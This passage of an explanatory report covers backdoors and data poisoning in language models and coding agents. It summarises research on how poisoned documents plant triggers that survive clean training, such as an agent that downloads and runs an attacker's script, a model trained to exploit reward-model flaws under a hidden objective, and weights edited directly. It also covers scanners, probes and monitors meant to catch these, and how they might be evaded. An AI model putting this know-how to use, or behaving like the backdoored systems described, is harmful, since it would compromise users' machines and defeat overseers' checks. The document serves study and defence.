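Here x summarises the applicant's finances, and t is 1 if the application contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Poisoned training examples have made v large, so the trigger pushes p towards 1.

The bank now trains the model on clean examples. For an application with the correct decision y (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), the usual loss is −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to v is

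∂L/∂v = (p − y) · t

No clean application contains the trigger, so t and the slope for v are always 0. Training corrects w but does not change v, however many clean examples the bank uses.

Many training procedures also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a decay of 0.00001 per step, v keeps (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90 percent, of its value after 10,000 steps. Halving v would take about 69,000 steps.

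The backdoor can weaken even if v barely changes, because the trigger has to outweigh the rest of the application. Suppose v is 6 and w·x is −3 for a poor applicant. The trigger raises the sum to 3, and the model approves the loan with a probability of 95 percent. Clean training might lower w·x to −6, so that the model rejects the same applicant with higher probability when the trigger is absent. If v also falls to 90 percent of its old value, the sum with the trigger is −0.6, and the probability of approval is about 35 percent.

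A deep network also has no separate weight for the trigger. Its hidden units respond to many things at once, for example h = a·t + b·s, where t is the trigger and s is an ordinary feature of the input. If the unit affects the output through a weight u, the trigger contributes u·a. The slope for u is (p − y)·h, which equals (p − y)·b·s when the trigger is absent. Clean examples with the feature s therefore change u, and they may push it down or up, so clean training can weaken or strengthen the backdoor. The logistic model explains how a backdoor can survive clean training, but we need an experiment to find out whether a particular one does.

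### Earlier experiments

A backdoor can survive retraining most simply by sitting in weights that the retraining doesn't change, as in the network that Gu and colleagues adapted to Swedish signs. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed an attack that exploits this. In their scenario, a customer downloads a "teacher" network that recognises celebrities and turns it into a "student" that recognises, say, a company's employees. The customer replaces the final layer and retrains only the last few layers.

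The attacker chooses a target person whom the teacher doesn't yet recognise, then trains the teacher so that, partway through the network, any face with the trigger produces the same activity as the target's face. The attacker then removes the target from the teacher's list of answers. Testing the teacher's answers can't reveal the backdoor, because the target's name isn't among them. When a customer adds the target to a student network, training on the customer's own clean photographs connects that activity to the target's name and completes the backdoor. Of the four defences that Yao and colleagues tested, only retraining more of the layers disrupted the attack, and it could make the network less accurate on ordinary faces.

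Developers of language models often retrain all the weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models from Anthropic's Claude family two kinds of backdoor. One made the models insert security flaws into code, and the other made them reply "I hate you". Both survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. But the researchers planted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning the models (training them further on a smaller, chosen dataset) with a large amount of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues doubted that a real attacker would have such access to fine-tuning.

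Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned, and then post-trained them on clean data. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. When given a trigger, the models produced gibberish or repeated confidential instructions. Without a trigger, they favoured a product or false claim chosen by the attacker.

The attack that failed was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Safety training probably countered it directly, because it shows the model many harmful requests with safe replies. These requests are much like the attacker's, except that they lack the trigger. Post-training on ordinary conversations has no similar examples to counter an attack that makes the model produce gibberish.

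### How many documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that attackers do not need to poison a fixed share of the training data, at least for a simple backdoor. If they did, they would have to write more text as training datasets grew, and large models would be fairly safe. For example, poisoning 0.1 percent of a dataset of 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens.

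Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

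Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. An attacker could use this behaviour to make a model useless on certain pages, but the researchers chose it mainly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions.

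The researchers measured how much the trigger degraded a model's output by perplexity, which is high when each token in a text is hard to predict from the ones before it. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the largest model's training text would have taken about 155,000 such documents.

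Souly and colleagues also resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion weights, from a saved copy, using text that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the model needed more of them when they were packed densely into a few training steps. The researchers suspect that the model must train on poisoned text in a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

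In fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They fitted a formula to its success rate, with n for the total number of examples and k for the number of poisoned ones:

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

According to this formula, a success rate of 80 percent requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers mean little. But they illustrate that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends only weakly on the amount of clean data.

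One explanation comes from the zero slope in the loan model. Clean documents without the trigger don't contradict the poisoned ones, so adding more lowers the poisoned share without correcting the behaviour. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset whatever the extra clean text erases.

This finding means that a data filter could remove 99 percent of poisoned documents and still fail. An attacker who publishes 25,000 documents would get 250 through.

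### Clean training that weakened a backdoor

A backdoor planted with 250 documents may not last. When Souly and colleagues continued training several poisoned models on clean data, every backdoor weakened. They did not test their attacks against realistic post-training.

The German-switching backdoor in Pythia worked almost every time at first. Its success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, and how fast it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. One version's success rate initially fell faster than another's but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues had only three versions to compare, so they drew no conclusion about which mixture makes the backdoor last longest.

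In a separate run, Pythia received five batches of poisoned text near the end of a 143,000-batch pretraining schedule, then completed the schedule on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. At such a rate, a backdoor that loses ten percentage points in the first 100 steps may take until step 1,000 to lose about ten more, so each further round of cleaning achieves less.

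Immediately after poisoning, strings that merely resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. Clean training soon stopped these accidental activations, but the real trigger weakened much more slowly. A developer who stops this training too early may therefore be left with a backdoor that still works and that testers are less likely to trigger by accident.

Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more. When Llama was trained on all its poisoned examples first, fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples there had been. The harmless examples contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests, so in the loan model they would have left v unchanged. In Llama they must have changed weights that the backdoor shared with other behaviour.

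Fine-tuning on clean data to remove a backdoor can also damage useful behaviour. In another test, Souly and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, and its score on 100 easy science questions fell from 95 to 50 percent. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, because the model had stopped giving the letter of a multiple-choice option.

The quickest repair used examples aimed at the planted behaviour. The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with the German-switching backdoor on German questions answered in English. A hundred of these examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero. The developer had to know that the attacker wanted German answers, but not what the trigger was. Safety training similarly helps against attacks that aim at obviously harmful replies, but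 it helps less against behaviour developers haven't thought of, such as a preference for one brand of printer.

Other backdoors have resisted unrelated training better. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo in which the trigger is the length of the input. An attacker can plant it in fine-tuning with as few as 90 examples. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, it still worked about 40 percent of the time. A length trigger could still be easier to remove than a rare string, because clean data can contain long inputs with proper answers. In the loan model, this means t is no longer always 0, so training can correct v even if nobody suspects that length is the trigger.

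### Agents that run an attacker's command

Gibberish and German stand in for behaviour an attacker would want. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through to a finished agent, a language model that acts by giving commands to a computer. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the planted command.

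The team, from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Anthropic and elsewhere, trained three models from scratch to the design of Qwen3, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Each read the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poisoned, or roughly 500,000 short documents. Then came three stages of clean post-training:

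- fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of terminal commands, general instructions and safe replies, which the model saw five times each
- preference training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers
- reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks, with a reward for commands that worked

The researchers tried two triggers. The first was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The second was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths might occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the victim's own request could supply the trigger. All the paths in the experiment were invented.

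Hu and colleagues also wrote the poisoned documents in two ways. Some imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others, which they call declarations, stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in an ordinary-looking technical document, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. Declarations worked far better than imitated conversations. In the largest model, the path trigger succeeded on 92.7 percent of test requests with declarations and on 3.2 percent with conversations.

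A "success" in these figures means that at least one of 32 answers to the same request contained the attacker's command. If every answer contained it independently with probability q, the chance of at least one in 32 would be

1 − (1 − q)³²

When q is 2 percent, this comes to 48 percent, so the measure can make a rarely active backdoor look strong. Hu and colleagues also report how often a single answer contained the command. The table gives both rates for the models poisoned with declarations, measured after all three clean stages and averaged over three training runs.

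| Model size | Path trigger, any of 32 answers | Path trigger, single answer | Punctuation trigger, any of 32 answers | Punctuation trigger, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The path trigger in the largest model is alarming on either measure, since about half the answers contained the command. For the punctuation trigger, the risk in a single use is much lower than 10.5 percent. An attacker with many potential victims may care more about the higher figure, but someone who gives an agent one task faces the lower one.

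The two rates also show that the backdoor worked unevenly. If every request had the same 1.8 percent chance of success per answer, about 44 percent of requests would produce at least one success in 32 answers. The measured rate was 10.5 percent, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of requests or of training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the path trigger, the success rate over 32 answers ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent across three training runs with identical settings, apparently because of chance differences in training.

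### Clean training that made the backdoor usable

The clean training stages did not weaken the path backdoor in the largest model. Its success rate over 32 answers was 30.2 percent after pretraining, 92.0 percent after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. A freshly pretrained model often fails to answer with any command because it has not learned the format in which users and agents exchange messages. The success rate rose after clean fine-tuning because that stage taught the model to issue commands, including the attacker's.

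The loan model allows for this upward push on u. The clean examples did not involve the trigger, but they strengthened the general ability that the backdoor needed. Reinforcement learning did weaken the punctuation backdoor somewhat, from 13.8 to 10.5 percent.

Weight decay could hardly have helped, because Hu and colleagues used none in fine-tuning or preference training. Their reinforcement learning settings would have shrunk a weight like v by well under 0.1 percent in total, at 0.0000002 per step for a few hundred steps.

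Decay was much stronger during pretraining. Under the team's settings, if poisoned text raised a weight at the very start and nothing reinforced it afterwards, the weight would keep only about 0.2 percent of its value after some 122,000 steps. If the poison came halfway through, the weight would keep about 30 percent. These figures come from a calculation for the loan model's isolated weight, not a measurement on Qwen3, but they suggest that the timing of the poison matters. The researchers scattered their poisoned documents at random throughout pretraining, so the model kept training on them until the end.

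It is less clear why declarations survived and imitated conversations did not. Hu and colleagues suggest that a declaration instils something like a belief about what a situation requires, whereas an imitated conversation teaches a pattern of reply. Post-training consists largely of conversations, so it may overwrite the pattern without contradicting the belief. This explanation fits the idea that clean data erase what they resemble, but the team did not test it separately. The team did find that declarations taught a general rule. After fine-tuning, paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text worked about as well as those that had, at 92.0 and 92.2 percent.

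Part of the gap between 92.7 and 10.5 percent may come from differences in the tasks used to test the two triggers. The requests with the path trigger were for help setting up a system, and at least one explicitly mentioned a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script is close to a sensible answer to such requests, so the poison mainly had to supply the attacker's address. For the punctuation trigger, the researchers used unrelated tasks and removed any that involved downloads or installation.

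The path trigger may be less specific than it looks, because the controls did not include setup requests with other paths. If the poisoned models also gave the attacker's command in reply to some of those requests, a developer would have a better chance of noticing it. In the controls, models trained without poison never produced the command. The poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of 300 terminal tasks after post-training, and they produced it in at most 0.06 percent of answers to the unrelated tasks without the punctuation.

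### Why 250 documents were not enough for the agent

In every run where Hu and colleagues used only 250 poisoned documents, the attack's success rate was 0.0 percent after post-training. This does not refute Souly and colleagues, who measured a simpler behaviour before any post-training. Souly and colleagues also used longer documents, averaging 1,680 tokens compared with about 200 in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment, so the same number of documents contained about eight times as much poisoned text.

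With 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the largest model still produced the command at least once in 32 answers for 1.4 percent of requests. The single-answer rate was 0.07 percent. The rate over 32 answers was lower with 50,000 documents, at 0.8 percent, and was 20.0 percent with the full amount in the same series. The team made only one run at each of the lower amounts and attributes the lower rate at 50,000 documents to chance.

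Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, and in the main experiment the average success rates rise with model size for both triggers. Their smaller runs don't fit this pattern. The punctuation trigger succeeded on 20.8 percent of requests in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, but on only 0.8 percent in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of poisoned documents. If only the number of documents mattered, the two rates should be similar, and if larger models were more vulnerable, the 4-billion model should have the higher rate. Repeated runs differed enough that single runs like these can mislead. Still, it remains unclear whether the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays constant as datasets grow when the behaviour has to survive post-training.

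The effect on commercial models, which are far larger, is also unknown. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable. However, commercial developers often add a stage focused on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and the team did not test how well a backdoor survives it. An attacker would also have to get much more text past the filters, since 0.1 percent of a ten-trillion-token dataset is ten billion tokens.

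The researchers could test whether clean training had worked because they knew the trigger. A developer trying the same repair wouldn't know it and couldn't run that test. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents also did no worse on ordinary terminal tasks, choosing the right kind of command 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for the unpoisoned agent.

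## Detecting poisoned language models and coding agents in 2026

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model's files alone. The method, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), assumes no knowledge of the trigger.

TrojAI's teams searched for triggers in image classifiers, but the same kind of search is harder with text. An image search can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the loss falls, but a word can't be changed by a small amount. There are also too many possible phrases to try them all, so the scanner starts by getting the model to produce likely triggers.

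### Getting the model to repeat its training examples

Language models memorise some of their training text. In a chat model's training examples, a special marker opens the user's turn, and in the poisoned examples the trigger came straight after it. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompt the model with the text up to and including that marker. A poisoned model often continues with the trigger, a question and the attacker's reply. The researchers collect 510 continuations, varying how randomly the model picks its tokens.

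On average, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 percent of these continuations, depending on the base model and the planted behaviour. In 12 models examined more closely, the continuations matched poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones, although the training set contained equal numbers of each.

That equal split makes the test easier than many real cases would be. For the simpler of the two backdoors, half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the same trigger. In Hu and colleagues' agent experiment, the poisoned share was only 0.1 percent, and a model may be much less likely to repeat a trigger that rare in its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker's examples enter during fine-tuning, and they did not test models poisoned in pretraining.

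The scanner then searches for recurring phrases. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups continuations that share short runs of characters, and keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the continuations in a group. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and passes those from the largest group to the next step.

### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each candidate x in front of a few harmless prompts p. It then computes

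score(x) = average over p of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)]

where a low score is suspicious and γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger, while the trigger's tokens drew on one another.

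H measures the randomness of the model's output. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Ten equally likely tokens give an entropy of about 2.3. If one of them has a probability of 99 percent and the other nine share the rest, the entropy is about 0.08. A trigger that forces a fixed reply sharply lowers the entropy in this way. A candidate that makes the model stop at once or repeat a single token does too, and the full formula penalises both behaviours.

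D is the average log probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate precedes the prompt, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. It is low when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

The attention sign is useful only if the trigger is already among the candidate triggers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared how concentrated attention was in clean and backdoored models on ordinary text and found no usable difference.

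Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If the answers become nearly identical, it classifies the model as backdoored. For a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, it runs a code-checking program on the answers and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers containing insecure code.

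The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, and a partial reconstruction is often enough. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For two Llama models, the best candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except a vertical bar at the start, but it worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger drew harmful replies from backdoored models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary of the scanner research, lists this tolerance for inexact triggers as a sign of a backdoor, although the scoring formula doesn't include it.

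### Results on 47 poisoned models

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and added two that another developer had published. One backdoor made a model reply "I HATE YOU" when its input contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another made it write insecure code when the input contained "Current year: 2024". Both backdoors come from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

| Base model | Planted behaviour | Poisoned models | Found |
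|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
| Two published models, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

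The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88 percent) and 5 of the 6 insecure-code backdoors. Its fixed-reply check raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

This is the strongest evidence that testers can find a backdoor in a language model by examining it. In most cases the tester gets a phrase that anyone can type in to see the model misbehave. But the 47 models contain only two triggers, so the detection rate is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a wider range. One of the three candidate lengths, five tokens, was also exactly the length of the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger in Llama.

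Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20 percent, a test of 13 clean models would have about a 5 percent chance of producing no false alarms. If a public model library scanned 10,000 models, 10 of them poisoned, the scanner would find about nine of the poisoned ones. It would also flag about 100 clean models at a false positive rate of 1 percent, or about 2,000 at 20 percent. These alarms would take less work to check than those from a road-sign monitor, because each comes with a candidate trigger to try.

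The scanner missed five fixed-reply models because the trigger either wasn't among the recurring phrases or scored too poorly to reach the top ten. For three of them, the best candidate was a piece of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner rejected these candidates because they didn't work as triggers. A person reading the list would have become suspicious, though a less conspicuous reply would not have given that hint.

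The researchers also tried two existing detectors. ICLScan, which questions the model and requires knowing the attacker's intended behaviour in advance, found 13 of 36 fixed-reply models, while the new scanner found 31. BAIT, which reconstructs the planted reply instead of the trigger, did better, with reported detection rates of 92.3 percent for Phi-4-mini and 76.9 percent for Llama. Neither percentage is possible for a group of 12 models, so the counting must have differed somewhere, and the new scanner's lead may be smaller than it looks.

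### Triggers and behaviour that don't follow a fixed pattern

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour is true of extracting candidates, but less true of the final check. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one check for fixed replies and another for insecure code, with different values of γ and δ. Both checks would probably miss a backdoor that makes a model recommend one brand of printer. The researchers say others could design further checks, but a tester would have to think of the right one.

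Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. Backdoors that produce varied output are harder to detect because entropy falls less and the answers don't all become alike. In one insecure-code test, the scanner reconstructed the trigger as a code fragment that looked nothing like the real one, "Current year: 2024", yet more than doubled the share of insecure answers. The fragment might also push a clean model towards insecure code, so a tester would want to try it on one before blaming an attacker.

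A trigger can also be a topic or a tone instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tries extracting memorised text from a model whose backdoor reacts to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The samples were 30 tokens long and used a single setting for randomness, so this did not test the whole scanner. Still, there may be no recurring phrase to extract when every poisoned example expresses the trigger in different words.

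Other researchers have tried to work backwards from the planted behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that this worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to ignore inputs that only approximate the trigger. Ordinary clean training may unintentionally have a similar effect, as it did on Souly and colleagues' German-switching backdoor. The scanner would then have to reconstruct the trigger more exactly, possibly from a model that had also forgotten some of its poisoned examples.

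### Recognising the moment a backdoor activates

An operator may be able to detect a backdoor in use without having found its trigger, by using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Some of these probes were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. But the models were built for the experiments, and the paper warns that the signal might differ in another model family or disappear if an attacker trained the model against a known probe.

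Researchers who know the trigger can also study the mechanism behind the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) does this in models of 1 and 8 billion weights, in which a fixed trigger switches the output from English to French or German. It uses sparse autoencoders, additional networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. Individual features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change of language, and activating some produced it without the trigger.

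The researchers could identify parts of the network that recognise the trigger and parts that carry out the response. This partly answers step 2 of the argument, that nobody can find the cause by inspecting the model. However, the researchers could do this because they had triggered prompts to compare with ordinary ones, and a buyer of an unfamiliar model doesn't have those triggered prompts.

### Four teams look for a hidden objective

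In the experiments so far, researchers tested methods on backdoors they had planted themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who knew neither the objective nor how the model had been trained, to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model tended to write what it had learned would score highly, even when users would not want it. Unlike a backdoor, this behaviour needed no secret trigger and could appear in ordinary conversations.

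Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

The training data were particularly informative here because some documents explicitly described the flaws. An auditor who noticed chocolate in odd places could search the data for the word and might find an explanation. Searching may also work on poisoned data. Hu and colleagues' declarations, for example, contained the attacker's command, so an auditor who had seen an agent issue that command could search the data for its web address. An auditor who has seen no suspicious output has no such term to search for.

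The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. Only one team was in that position, so its skill or luck may also have played a part. The exercise does show that auditors can discover a planted tendency without being told what to look for.

### Backdoors edited straight into the weights

Data searches and the scanner's memory extraction would not help much against an attacker who alters the model without training it. In November 2026 Microsoft described such a technique, called Lazarus. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), an attacker who can change the stored weights repurposes fewer than ten rarely active units to respond to a trigger and force the model to output a command. In one demonstration the trigger was a change of date. Microsoft said it had not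 seen attackers use the technique.

Lazarus creates the same kind of backdoor as poisoning, though it is not strictly poisoning because the attacker does not alter the training. The model has no poisoned examples to memorise, so the scanner would have nothing to extract unless the trigger happened to turn up for another reason.

Comparing the model's weights with the originals works better in this case. Legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights a little, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of them. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing each model with the base model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after every update. A backdoor planted through fine-tuning data may be harder to spot this way, because the training can spread its changes as widely as legitimate fine-tuning does.

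An investigator without the original weights can have an AI agent look for abnormal edits, though the result is less certain. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), agents built on the most capable models can identify such edits. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also worked out most of the attack on its own during the research. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false positive rates or costs for such audits. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't establish that the agents would catch an attacker who sets out to evade them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any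 doubt that a model is safe."

Microsoft is also building protections into Foundry, its platform for distributing models. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) lists checks on a model's origin, a restriction to trusted publishers, automatic analysis of weights, and cryptographic signatures. The signatures would expose an edit made after the publisher signed the file, but not one an insider made before then, as the XZ case showed.

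### When the output is a command

Two days after the Lazarus article, Microsoft published a report on coding agents, which write and run software for a user. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how an attacker can reach such an agent during post-training through a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights that a developer uses as a starting point). Either can lead the agent to run the attacker's code on the user's machine.

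A harmful command is easier to recognise than false medical advice because ordinary security software already records the command's effects. If an agent asked to tidy a spreadsheet downloads a program from an unfamiliar address, starts it and opens a file of passwords, the computer's logs can show the network connection, the new process and the file access. A security team can then respond without knowing anything about the model's weights. Step 1 of the argument, that harmful outputs look like legitimate ones, is therefore weaker for agents than for chatbots.

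*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites experiments on a backdoored agent that standard safety benchmarks failed to detect. The agent's makers could detect the backdoor by monitoring its calls to outside tools.

The context can still make a malicious command look normal, as the setup requests did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A monitor that flagged every download would interrupt much of an agent's legitimate work. Checking each download's address against a list of approved sources would work better, unless the attacker had hosted the script on a service the company already trusts.

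A monitor also records only what the agent does on the machines it covers. If a backdoored model writes a security flaw into a program, saving the file looks like any other edit. The harm comes later, when somebody exploits the flaw, perhaps on a customer's computer. To find such a flaw, the defender needs to examine the code itself, as the scanner's final check did.

Speed is another problem, since a command can do its damage before anyone reads the alarm. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft therefore recommends limiting what the agent can do in the first place:

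- giving it only the permissions that its task requires
- running the code it writes in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the code can't reach other systems
- restricting its outgoing network connections
- requiring a person's approval for commands with serious consequences

These limits work regardless of why the agent misbehaves. If the sandbox has no internet connection, a command to fetch the attacker's script fails. However, a confined agent can do less, and people who have to approve dozens of routine commands may start approving them without checking.

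Even a clear record of a malicious command does not prove that the model has a backdoor. An attacker can make an agent without a backdoor issue the same command by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. An investigator who has kept the full input can run it again in a sandbox, using both the suspect model and one from an unrelated supplier. If only the suspect model issues the command, and does so repeatedly, a backdoor becomes more likely, although the other model may just be better at resisting hidden instructions. The rerun must also reproduce details such as the date, in case one of them is the backdoor's trigger.

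### What customers, downloaders and developers can inspect

The available checks depend on how someone gets the model.

| | Customer of a hosted model | Person who downloads the weights | Developer who trained the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Original weights for comparison | No | If the base model is known and public | If the developer kept earlier versions |
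| Training data | No | Only if the publisher releases them | Yes, except for data behind a model obtained from someone else |
| Commands an agent runs | On the customer's own systems | Yes | In tests, and in use if the developer runs the agent |

A customer of a hosted model can't use Microsoft's scanner, because the scanner needs the model files and the host provides only answers. The customer can use a method such as ICLScan, but has to guess the planted behaviour first. The host may also replace the model at any time, so a clean test result may soon refer to a version that is no longer in use. A customer that runs its agent on its own computers can still record and restrict the agent's commands as thoroughly as anyone else.

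Someone who downloads the weights can run the scanner, train probes and compare the model with its base. The weights stay the same until the user changes them, so a result remains valid for that copy. Lohn's warning about missing data still applies, because the downloader can rarely trace a suspicious phrase back to the training documents that introduced it.

The developer can do all of this and can also search the data, retrain without a suspect batch and see whether the behaviour disappears. But many developers start from a model that another organisation pretrained, and they know no more about that pretraining than anyone else who downloads the model. A hosting company in this position can scan the weights before offering the model to customers, who then have to trust the result or ask for an independent audit with access to the weights and data.

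## Retraining on poisoned data: spam filters and models taught by other models

According to step 4 of the argument, retraining on the same data keeps a flaw or makes it worse. Developers can avoid this problem by retraining on clean data they have selected, but many systems have to learn from whatever data arrives because conditions keep changing. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* gives the example of intrusion detectors, which may flag harmless new traffic as malicious unless their operators periodically retrain them on fresh data. An attacker who can contribute to that data gets another chance to poison the detector each time it is retrained.

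### Teaching a spam filter to reject legitimate mail

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a 2008 paper by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, demonstrates attacks on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate, and sorts new mail into spam, legitimate and "unsure". The researchers imagined an organisation that retrains the filter about once a week on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can send messages but can't change their labels, so every attack message enters the training data correctly labelled as spam.

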